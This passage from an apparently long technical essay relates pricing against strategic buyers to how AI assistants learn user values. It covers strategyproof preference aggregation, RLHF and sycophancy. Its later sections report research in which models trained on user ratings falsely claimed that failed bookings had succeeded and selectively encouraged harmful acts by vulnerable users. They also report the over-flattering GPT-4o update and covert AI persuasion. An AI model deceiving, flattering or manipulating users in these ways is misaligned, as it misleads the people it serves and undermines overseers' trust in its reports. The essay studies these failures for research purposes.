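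In *Bisection-Based Pricing for Repeated Contextual Auctions against Strategic Buyer*, Zhiyanov and Drutsa (2020) achieve O(log² T) regret for a single buyer without assumptions about the contexts. Their method extends binary search to many features using integral geometry, the field from which Paes Leme and Schneider took intrinsic volumes, and adapts the penalty rounds to products that keep changing. A seller can therefore have low regret even when the contexts are adversarial and the buyer is strategic, as long as the buyer discounts the future and the value is a fixed function of the features.

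Without the assumption that values are linear, the best possible strategic regret is of order T^(d/(d+1)), as Drutsa (2020) showed in *Optimal Non-parametric Learning in Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyer*. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 with three features and a million rounds, compared with about 190 for log² T.

### Secret sampling and random prices

The episodes in CORP limit when an answer can affect prices. Huh and Kandasamy (2025), in *Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing*, instead limit the chance that it affects them at all. In their Sparse Update Mechanism, or SUM, each round goes like this:

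1. The seller secretly picks a pricing rule before seeing the product. With probability ε, the rule is a single random price. Otherwise, it is the rule that a standard learning algorithm recommends.
2. The buyer sees the product's features and submits a sealed bid, without knowing the price.
3. The seller reveals the price, and the buyer gets the product at that price if the bid was at least as high.
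4. The seller secretly tosses a biased coin. With a small probability ρ, the learning algorithm gets to use the bid, and otherwise the seller ignores it from then on.

Suppose a buyer with value 0.8 bids 0.6. A random price falls between the two with probability 0.2, and the buyer then misses a purchase that would have gained them 0.1 on average, so the lie costs about 0.02 on average when the price is random. If the price is random with probability ε = 0.1, the average cost is 0.002 per lie. The benefit is at most 2ργ/(1 − γ), because the bid influences later prices only if the secret coin selects it. With γ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.0001, the benefit is at most 0.0018, which is less than the average cost of the lie.

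A smaller lie is harder to deter because its cost shrinks with the square of its size. Underbidding by 0.1 costs only about 0.0005, less than the possible benefit. Huh and Kandasamy therefore choose ρ small enough to keep every bid within ε/4 of the true value, or 0.025 in this example. Their formula then selects about one round in 18 million. A seller with a million rounds would almost certainly learn nothing, so the guarantee is useful only over far more rounds.

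Golrezaei, Jaillet and Liang (2019), in *Incentive-aware Contextual Pricing with Non-parametric Market Noise*, had already used random prices to discourage lying. In their auctions, the seller occasionally picks one bidder at random and offers the item only to that bidder, at a random price. They show that the number of seriously false bids then grows only logarithmically with time, and that regret is of order √T for a fixed number of features.

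SUM gives a stronger kind of guarantee when there are several buyers. Huh and Kandasamy's bound holds at every *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one per buyer, such that no buyer could gain by changing only their own. There may be many equilibria, and some may be much worse for the seller than others, but the seller doesn't have to predict which one the buyers will reach. This kind of guarantee would also be useful for an AI system whose raters want different things from it.

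The true values can be any sequence and don't have to be linear in the features, but the benchmark is weaker, because SUM's regret is measured only against the best fixed linear pricing rule (a weighted sum of the features plus a constant). The regret also includes a term of order εT, so with ε = 0.1 the seller may keep losing an amount of order 0.1 per round. A smaller ε reduces this loss but increases the running time, which is (T/ε) raised to a power of order 1/ε². Huh and Kandasamy prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of trade-off entirely, even with truthful buyers, unless some famously hard problems have fast randomised solutions.

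SUM also needs the buyer to submit a sealed bid, not just a yes or no. From a bid of 0.6, the seller can tell how the buyer would have responded to every possible price, so the learning algorithm can work out what each pricing rule would have earned. To use SUM, the assistant with the promoted hotels would have to ask "what is the most you would put up with?" before revealing how many it planned to show. If the user sees the number first and answers yes or no, they can save their false complaints for numbers just below their limit, where they lose almost nothing by lying. With a sealed answer, they have to decide whether to lie before they know how much they would lose.

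## Answers from many people

When two people share an assistant that treats them as one user, their truthful answers can rule out every possible θ. Suppose Ana and Ben share the travel assistant. Ana's weights are 0.7 on urgency and 0.4 on reversibility, and Ben's are 0.4 and 0.7.

1. The first task is very urgent and impossible to undo, with x = (1, 0). The assistant tries 0.65 and Ana says "fine", so the first weight must be at least 0.65.
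2. The second task is not urgent and is completely reversible, with x = (0, 1). The assistant tries 0.65 and Ben says "fine", so the second weight must be at least 0.65.
3. The third task has x = (0.6, 0.8). The lowest threshold still possible is 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.91, so the assistant expects a certain "fine" at 0.91. But Ana's threshold is 0.74 and Ben's is 0.80, so whoever answers says "too much".

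The knowledge set is now empty. A learner that tried midpoints instead wouldn't detect the problem, just as it wouldn't detect a single wrong answer. It would end up with weights of about 0.65 for both features, which neither person has.

Collecting more answers doesn't help, because Ana and Ben disagree systematically. On the first task, Ana accepts every level between 0.4 and 0.7 and Ben refuses every one. If they answer equally often, half the answers about these levels will be "fine" however many the assistant collects, and a majority vote depends on who answered more. The size of their disagreement also varies with the task, so methods that assume the same noise on every task don't apply. Their thresholds are 0.30 apart on the first task, 0.06 apart on the third, and identical whenever a task is as urgent as it is reversible. Treating Ben's answers as corruption doesn't work either,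 because the number of "wrong" answers could then grow in proportion to T.

Asking the same person twice helps distinguish disagreement between people from random inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this kind of check should be done before trying to personalise a reward model.

### A hidden mix of buyers

In December 2025, Lykouris and colleagues studied a seller whose customers come in K types, each with its own θ. Each round's buyer comes at random from a fixed mix of these types, though the contexts can still be adversarial. The seller doesn't know the types, their shares or K, and sees only whether the buyer accepts the price. Regret is measured against a seller who knows the mix but not the current buyer's type.

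If half the buyers are like Ana and half like Ben, the best prices are:

| Product | Price both accept | Average revenue | Price one accepts | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| (0, 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The best price is Ben's threshold for the first product and Ana's for the other two. No single θ gives all three prices, because one that gave 0.40 for the first two products would give only 0.56 for the third.

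The seller can't tell from a single bit which type answered, so they can't keep a separate knowledge set for each type. But they can learn the share of buyers who accept each price. For a given product, this share falls in at most K steps as the price rises. On the first two products, a mix of Ana and Ben produces the same steps as a mix of one buyer with weights 0.7 and 0.7 and another with weights 0.4 and 0.4. The third product separates the two mixes, because the first has steps at 0.74 and 0.80 and the second has steps at 0.56 and 0.98.

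The algorithm is called optimistic posterior sampling. It starts with a long list of candidate mixes, each with a weight, and each round goes like this:

1. Pick a candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
2. Charge the price that would earn the most on this product if the candidate were correct.
3. Record a sale as 1 and a refusal as 0. Penalise each candidate by the squared difference between this number and the chance of a sale that it predicted.
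4. Reduce the penalty slightly for candidates that promise high revenue, so that the seller tests them. Then multiply each weight by e^(−penalty).

Suppose the seller charges 0.70 for the first product, and the true mix is half and half. The candidate with the true mix predicts a 50% chance of a sale, so its penalty is 0.25 every time. The candidate "everyone is like Ana" predicts 100%, so its penalty is 0 after a sale and 1 after a refusal, or 0.5 on average. After 20 such offers, its weight relative to that of the true mix has typically fallen by a factor of about 150, ignoring the small bonus for optimism.

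There are infinitely many possible mixes, so the full version uses a fine grid of them. It also lowers each price by a tiny random amount, because a candidate whose threshold is slightly off could otherwise predict a sale when the buyer refuses. Mixes with many types start with less weight, so the seller doesn't need to know K.

The regret is at most of order K√(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better than order √(KdT) once T is large enough. With three features and a million rounds, leaving out constants, these are:

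| Types of buyer | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,500 | 2,400 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 5,500 |

With a single type, the corresponding figure for d log log T is about 13. Adding a second type makes such a difference because the seller now has to estimate the share of buyers of each type, as in an opinion poll. If 4/7 of the buyers are like Ana, prices of 0.40 and 0.70 earn the same on the first product. To find out whether the share is slightly above or below 4/7, the seller has to try the higher price many times.

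For a single feature, Lykouris and colleagues closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds, and the best rate is √(KT). The general algorithm is impractical because the number of candidates grows exponentially with d and K. If the seller learns each buyer's type after the round, an efficient algorithm achieves the same K√(dT). An assistant often has an even easier problem, since it may know who is asking before it acts. It can then keep a separate θ for Ana and for Ben, and its loss is at most the sum of the two single-user losses.

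### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Developers of language models usually can't do this, because they train one model for everybody. They pool comparisons from many raters and fit a single reward model, treating disagreement as noise around a shared truth. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure is in effect a voting rule. If comparisons are unlimited and each response's score can be set independently, the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their *Borda count*, which measures how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative.

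*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the Borda count picks red, although three of the five like blue best. Without green, which everyone ranks below red, blue would win by 3 to 2. The result therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies can change the learned scores.

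The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If two of the three who like blue best pretend to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 points and blue wins with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their answers.

Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when a reward model is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted weights θ may score a response below another one that every rater likes less. One θ has to fit all the comparisons at once, so fitting the dominant ones may mean misranking a pair on which everyone agrees.

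Averaging can also produce values that nobody holds. Averaging Ana's and Ben's weights gives 0.55 and 0.55, so on very urgent tasks a system using those weights would be too bold for Ben and too timid for Ana. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of people's judgements about humanitarian aid, keeps several value vectors and chooses among them according to known characteristics. This is meant to avoid fitting a single reward to many cultures, which could produce a rule that none of them holds.

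Pooling answers also hides how strongly people feel. Two responses will each win half the time whether every rater is indifferent between them or the raters split into two equal groups with strong, opposite preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two per person can reveal the whole mix of types under mild conditions. A developer could therefore learn much more from the same number of answers by recording which ones came from the same person.

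Sometimes the conflict comes from requiring a single best response. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) looked at which responses Malaysian participants found acceptable. Keeping only the most popular response to each prompt discarded others that a majority had also accepted.

### Averages, medians and exaggeration

Suppose three raters must each report a number between 0 and 1 for the level they want an assistant to use on some task. Their true wishes are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9.

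| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the assistant uses the average, the first rater gains by reporting 0, which lowers the level from 0.60 to 0.47. The third rater can then raise it partway back by reporting 1. Without limits on the reports, the first rater could have got exactly 0.4 by reporting −0.2. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) note in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that a single person can move an average anywhere they like.

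With the median, the first rater can report anything from 0 to 0.5 and the level stays at 0.5. They can change it only by reporting more than 0.5, which moves it further from what they want. Similarly, the third rater wants a higher level but can only lower it, and the second already has the level they want. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by lying. The median is strategyproof as long as everyone prefers levels closer to their own.

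With an even number of raters, a rater can gain by misreporting if the assistant takes the midpoint of the two middle reports. For example, if two raters want 0.4 and 0.8, the first can report 0 and get exactly 0.4. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount Hervé Moulin's solution of adding a fictitious voter with a fixed report.

Yes or no answers are enough to find the median. If all three raters react to every level and the assistant does a binary search that follows the majority, it ends up at the middle threshold.

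With several features, the median can be generalised in more than one way. The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported value vectors. A minority can't move it arbitrarily far, but it isn't strategyproof. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in contrived cases a rater can misreport to bring the result closer to what they want by any factor, but that the gain is bounded when there are many raters with varied opinions. Their proof also suggests that raters gain by exaggerating on whichever issue already divides people most, which widens that divide and encourages more exaggeration, until the other issues stop affecting the result.

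The other option is to take the median of each weight separately. This *coordinate-wise median* remains strategyproof for individuals who want the resulting vector to be close to their own, but it can produce odd results. Suppose one rater cares only about urgency, with weights (1, 0, 0), another only about cost and a third only about reversibility. The median of each weight is 0, so the assistant ignores all three features. Each rater is at distance 1 from this result but would be only 0.82 from the average. All three would gain by agreeing to report the average, so the rule isn't strategyproof for groups. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (2020) cites a proof that with m features, the raters' total distance from the result is at most √m times the smallest possible.

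### When raters train a model strategically

Raters usually care about what the model does, not about the vector θ, which makes it harder to get them to answer honestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can apply to travel. One rater values only speed and the other only flexibility. Option A scores 0.5 on both features, and option B scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on flexibility. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so the model learns to choose A. If the first rater pretends to dislike flexibility as much as they like speed, A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and the model chooses B. The first rater's real benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

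Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters are vulnerable to such lies. With one of them, a single liar can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

They also prove that complete protection can greatly reduce the average benefit. With k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case, or a tenth with ten raters, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the problem into an election. Under a classic theorem, a strategyproof election must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter ignores everyone else, and choosing between the same two options fails when both are bad.

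Their own method accepts a small incentive to lie:

1. Estimate a separate θ for each rater from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out how uncertain each estimate is.
3. Take the coordinate-wise median of the estimates, and consider every median that the uncertainty allows.
4. Choose the behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method requires a model that can adjust each feature independently. In the example, more speed means less flexibility, so a rater can influence one by lying about the other. When features are independent, the gain from lying is at most of order √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons per rater. The gain also depends on how well those comparisons cover everything the model might do, since a lie could steer the model towards behaviour that nobody has compared.

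With k raters who each make n comparisons, the loss in quality is at most of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring coverage and logarithmic factors. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second unless each rater also makes more comparisons. The two terms are equal when n = k³, which for 100 raters means a million comparisons each. Real losses may be far smaller than this upper bound, but the first term relies on the median weight being close to the average. If 60% of raters give privacy a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.4, however many raters there are.

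### Counting only the direction of each vote

In the travel example, the lie worked because the strength of the false preference counted. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that count only which of two responses each rater prefers. If the model applies such a rule to each query separately, nobody can gain by exaggerating. One such rule picks a rater at random for each query and follows that rater's choice.

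Ordinary RLHF with pooled comparisons is close to this rule. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it has the same effect on each person's welfare, on average, as answering every query with the choice of a randomly drawn rater, so it is strategyproof if raters' answers contain no randomness. This doesn't contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, because the methods they tested combine estimates of how much each rater cares. The result also assumes that the model faces the same mix of queries in use as in training, and that it gives each response with the learned probability. A system that always gives the top-scoring response instead follows the Borda count and gives raters the same incentives.

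Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can lead to a choice that does more harm than good. Suppose 99 people would gain 0.01 each if a model included home addresses in its answers, and one person would lose 10. A random rater would say yes 99% of the time, although the total effect is a loss of about 9. The one person's loss could be any size without changing that percentage, so the worst-case loss is unlimited.

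Wojtowicz and colleagues found much smaller losses on real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. Raters on kidney allocation and food donations disagreed mostly about how much things matter, not about which way to decide. But pooled RLHF, the strategyproof rule and even the rule that maximised total welfare each left some of the 2,387 people who had rated language model responses worse off than a model that chose at random would have. A rule that guaranteed everyone a minimum removed these harms but lowered the average benefit, mainly because a few people's wishes conflicted with everyone else's.

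### Influence and payment

Raters may also lie to gain influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation service that asks drivers about traffic and gives more weight to those who prove accurate. Suppose the truth is 1 for congestion and 0 for a clear road, and a driver's weight is 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who thinks congestion is 60% likely can expect a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 0.6, and twice that from reporting 0.8.

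The remedy is to reduce each driver's weight in proportion to the squared error of their report. A driver who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.28 from reporting 0.8, so honesty is now best. The service's regret against always following the most accurate driver grows like √T. Using the median report would also keep drivers honest, but its regret grows in proportion to T, because it doesn't follow the best driver even when that driver is always right. In experiments, all workers started with the same probability of being chosen, and the most accurate worker's probability rose to over 0.9, or to nearly 0.8 when only one worker answered per round.

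This works for traffic because road sensors later measure the true conditions, but no sensor can check a statement about someone's values. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and trusting users more if they prefer the better one. This partial check should catch careless users, though it could also penalise people with unusual tastes.

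Another approach is to charge raters for their influence. In the *VCG mechanism*, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, each person pays for the harm their report causes to others. In the travel example, the first rater would gain 0.25 by lying about flexibility but pay 0.5, the amount the second rater would lose. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) extends this idea to people who report comparisons instead of exact values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older payment schemes that can encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the truth. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

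### Raters, buyers and paying users

A rater in a group may gain by lying, unlike the sole user of an assistant. The rater usually loses nothing by lying because someone else will receive the model's response, so impatience doesn't discourage raters from lying as it can buyers.

A large group limits what one rater can do. If the result is the average of 1,000 reports, changing one report from 0.4 to 0 lowers it by only 0.0004. A hundred raters doing this together would lower it by 0.04, so an organised campaign is a bigger concern than a lone liar. Buyers want to seem to value the product less than they do, while raters exaggerate in whichever direction they differ from the rest of the group, and have no reason to lie if everyone agrees. Bidders in an auction are somewhere in between because, as Golrezaei and colleagues point out, one bidder's bid also affects the others.

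A user who pays for a service may be tempted to understate their satisfaction to get a lower price. Robertson and Koyejo (2023), in *No Bidding, No Regret*, designed a pricing scheme for services such as image generators, where users learn what a picture is worth to them only after they see it. Several users compete for limited computing power, and each round goes like this:

1. With a small probability, the service gives a random user a free picture and asks whether it was worth more than some random amount.
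2. Otherwise, it estimates from earlier reports how much each user would value their request. It serves the user with the highest estimate and charges the second-highest estimate.
3. That user then reports whether the picture was worth the price.

Because the amounts in step 1 are random, the share of yes answers gives the average value, as with the random prices of Amin and colleagues. Suppose the estimates are 0.8 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so Ana pays 0.5. If she complains falsely, she lowers her own estimate but not her price, which depends on Ben's estimate. Once her estimate drops below 0.5, she loses pictures that are worth 0.8 to her and would have cost her 0.5.

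Errors in the estimates can make lying profitable, but the total gain is at most six times the sum of the errors over all rounds. If the estimates improve at a typical statistical rate, the loss in revenue and welfare over H rounds grows like H^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds. The scheme needs competing users because it relies on a second estimate to set the price. With only one user, the service is again selling to a single strategic buyer.

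Robertson and Koyejo also tested the scheme in reverse, to pay annotators for reading toxic comments. They simulated 5,000 rounds with ten annotators, each hurt by one kind of comment, such as threats or obscenity. Assigning comments according to the annotators' yes or no reports caused much less harm than assigning them at random, and did about as well as using exact reports of the harm. The simulated annotators reported their actual reactions, so the experiment doesn't test how well the scheme withstands lies. A known weakness is that a user can open extra accounts to collect more of the free pictures.

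## What approval leaves out about values

Even a truthful user with fixed values, who shares the assistant with nobody, can leave it with a wrong picture of those values. Saying "fine" to a step isn't the same as valuing it. To get from one to the other, the assistant needs five premises:

- The user understood what the assistant did.
- The features include everything that matters to the user.
- The assistant did not itself produce the reaction, for example through flattery.
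- The threshold is a weighted sum of the features.
- Approval expresses something the user values.

A seller can do without most of what approval leaves out. If a buyer accepts a price, the seller gets the money, whether or not the buyer understood the contract or regrets the purchase later. The pricing guarantees are about revenue, which depends only on the buyer's reaction.

### Steps the user cannot see

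The model assumes that the user reacts to the level the assistant actually chose. Suppose the threshold is 0.60. The assistant buys a ticket, a step of 0.9, but its message mentions only a held seat, a step of 0.5. The user says "fine" to what they read, and the assistant concludes that the threshold is at least 0.9. If it makes permanent cuts, it has discarded the true θ, though the density method could recover from a few such answers. But if developers reward the assistant for approval, misreporting can increase its reward in every round. The number of wrong answers then grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound on mistakes.

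Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in an experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

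One reply is that the assistant should ask for approval later, once the user has found out at the airport. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support from real ratings of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Some users had acted on its advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, and often regretted it. These conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But asking later helps only with mistakes that the user eventually discovers. Conversations in which users had come to believe something false got more thumbs-up than average, probably because the users hadn't noticed.

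People may even prefer the misleading version. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. Participants found the AI more informative and trusted AI more when it argued for the theory. An instruction to give only accurate information, which doesn't depend on anyone's approval, made the AI much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

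### A feature that nobody recorded

Suppose the user's weights are 0.7 on urgency, 0.4 on reversibility and −0.6 on disclosure, which measures how much private information a step reveals. The assistant records only urgency and reversibility. In the first year, urgent bookings go through an agent who asks for personal details, and disclosure is always half of urgency. The threshold is then

0.7 × urgency + 0.4 × reversibility − 0.6 × (0.5 × urgency) = 0.4 × urgency + 0.4 × reversibility.

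The assistant learns a weight of 0.4 on urgency instead of 0.7. That weight fits every reaction, so the assistant has no reason to suspect a missing feature. In the second year, the agent stops asking for details, and the website for less urgent bookings starts asking for them.

| Task | Urgency | Reversibility | Disclosure | True threshold | Assistant's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| urgent, year 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
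| not urgent, year 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| urgent, year 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| not urgent, year 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The assistant is now too cautious by 0.24 on urgent tasks and too bold by 0.24 on the others, although the user's values haven't changed. More answers in the first year would only have made it more confident in the wrong weight.

The guarantees for truthful answers hold in the first year because the user reacts exactly like someone with weights of 0.4 on both urgency and reversibility. They fail when the correlation changes. If every later task is like one of the last two rows, the reactions match weights of 0.8 on urgency and 0 on reversibility. A method for changing values can track this single change of length 0.57. The assistant would then choose good levels but wrongly conclude that the user no longer cares about reversibility.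 If disclosure instead varies unpredictably from task to task, it acts like a new shift of the threshold each time. The total corruption C₁ then grows in proportion to T, so the guarantees for wrong answers allow the loss to keep growing indefinitely.

The obvious remedy is to record more features, although nobody can list everything a user might care about. This helps even if disclosure is still always half of urgency, so that the assistant can't separate their weights. Suppose it starts out knowing only that each weight is between −1 and 1. After the first year, it would know the weight on reversibility, but its knowledge set would still allow any threshold from 0 to 0.8 for the last task in the table. Because this width is large, the assistant would know to ask. Without the extra feature, the width is close to zero and the assistant is confidently wrong.

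### Agreement as a substitute for quality

Something similar happens when people rate a language model's answers. Good answers often agree with the user, and raters can't always check whether an answer is correct. According to *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), the reward model therefore learns to treat agreement as part of quality, and no amount of preference data can fix this. The result is *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

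*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how training can turn a mild bias into a strong one. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time before training, and raters prefer agreement to a correction 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then has a reward 0.405 higher than a correction. Training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(β × reward), where β measures how strongly training favours high rewards, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After training, the model agrees 39% of the time if β is 1, and 76% of the time if β is 5.

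The bias can also favour corrections. Suppose raters prefer agreement to each of nine possible corrections, again 60% of the time, but prefer a tenth correction to agreement 99% of the time. The average reward is then slightly higher for corrections, so gentle training makes the model agree less.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For 30–40% of the prompts, responses that agreed with the user got a higher average reward than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made the model agree more often on these prompts and less often on the rest. So learning from comparisons doesn't always produce sycophancy, but where raters favour agreement, more ratings of the same kind won't correct this.

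They propose adding agreement as a feature and subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreement. In the example, a penalty of 0.405 would keep the model agreeing 30% of the time. They prove that this is the smallest change to the trained model that stops sycophancy from increasing, but they haven't tested the method. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only hint at their opinions. The model would still agree with mistaken users as often as it did before training.

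### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

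OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable responses, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The thumbs data was probably one of several causes, since OpenAI thinks changes to how the model used memory and recent data may also have contributed.

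The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users. A test that measures approval can't show that a model flatters too much if people approve of the flattery.

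OpenAI said in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*. OpenAI still regards user feedback as critical, but it promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good.

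### Reactions that the assistant produces

A seller's price doesn't usually change what a house is worth to the buyer, although some buyers judge a price against earlier ones. An assistant has many more ways to change a user's reaction, because it also talks to the user.

Suppose flattery raises the user's threshold from 0.60 to 0.80. An assistant that flatters the user and takes steps of 0.80 gets a "fine" every time, as it would from a user whose threshold had always been 0.80. Its symmetric loss is zero measured against the raised threshold, but 0.20 per task measured against the original one, or 200,000 over a million tasks. No algorithm can distinguish these two users from their reactions to flattering messages alone. To do so, the assistant would have to leave out the flattery on some randomly chosen tasks and check whether the user accepts less.

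Methods for independent drift don't solve this problem. They compare the learner with one that knows the current θ, so if the assistant has changed the user's values, steps that fit the new values count as correct.

In another experiment, Williams and colleagues simulated conversations with a therapy chatbot. The users wanted to do something harmful, but only 2% of them gave the chatbot good ratings for encouraging them. The model learned to recognise that 2% from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't change.

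The remedies tested were only partly effective. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the booking experiment, a second AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The study shows what training on such feedback can do, but not how often real users would reward manipulation.

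Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that these got more thumbs-up than average. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. We can't tell from the data how the same users would have rated a different response.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that weaken users' control over their own decisions. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses barely changed the share that weakened users' control. So a reward model can be less biased than raw thumbs data, but this one did little to prevent such responses.

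### How much an assistant can change a user's mind

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared covert and open persuasion in an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

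| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent change on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| eight weeks, covert | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| one conversation, open | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the threat chatbots pose to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. An assistant that asks "may I buy this ticket?" may have more influence, since the user is already discussing the decision with it. The user may also have weaker views about a booking than about economic policy.

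Open persuasion can be very effective. In experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than world championship debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage seemed to come from providing a lot of information quickly. However, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

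An assistant can change a user's reaction without distorting it. If it explains that a ticket is refundable and the user then says yes, that answer is better evidence of the user's values than an uninformed "no" would have been. But the reaction alone doesn't show whether good information or flattery changed the user's mind.

### When sales change later demand

Pricing researchers have also studied sellers who influence their own future demand. In Zou, Li and Zheng's *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), each purchase can change a state, such as the number of outstanding orders, that affects later customers. A longer queue of orders makes the service less attractive to the next customer. The seller sees the state but has to learn how purchases change it and how customers respond.

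Each sale therefore has two effects on revenue. It brings in the price p now, and it changes expected future revenue by an amount b, which Zou and colleagues call the purchase shadow. The seller should choose the price that maximises p + b multiplied by the probability of a sale. Suppose that probability is 1 − p:

| Effect of a purchase on future revenue (b) | Best price now |
|---|---|
| −0.20, because the queue gets longer | 0.60 |
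| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20, because buying becomes a habit | 0.40 |

Their algorithm learns b by comparing what happens after purchases and after refusals. Under their conditions, regret grows more slowly than T, even if values aren't linear in the customer's features. In simulations of a service with a queue, the algorithm's average regret was about 41% lower than that of a seller who took the queue into account but ignored the effect of a sale on later customers.

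They also describe two related 2026 models. In one, by Yuan and colleagues, purchases attract more customers. In the other, by Kostami and Koenigsberg, a firm sets prices while learning how it gains and loses customers.

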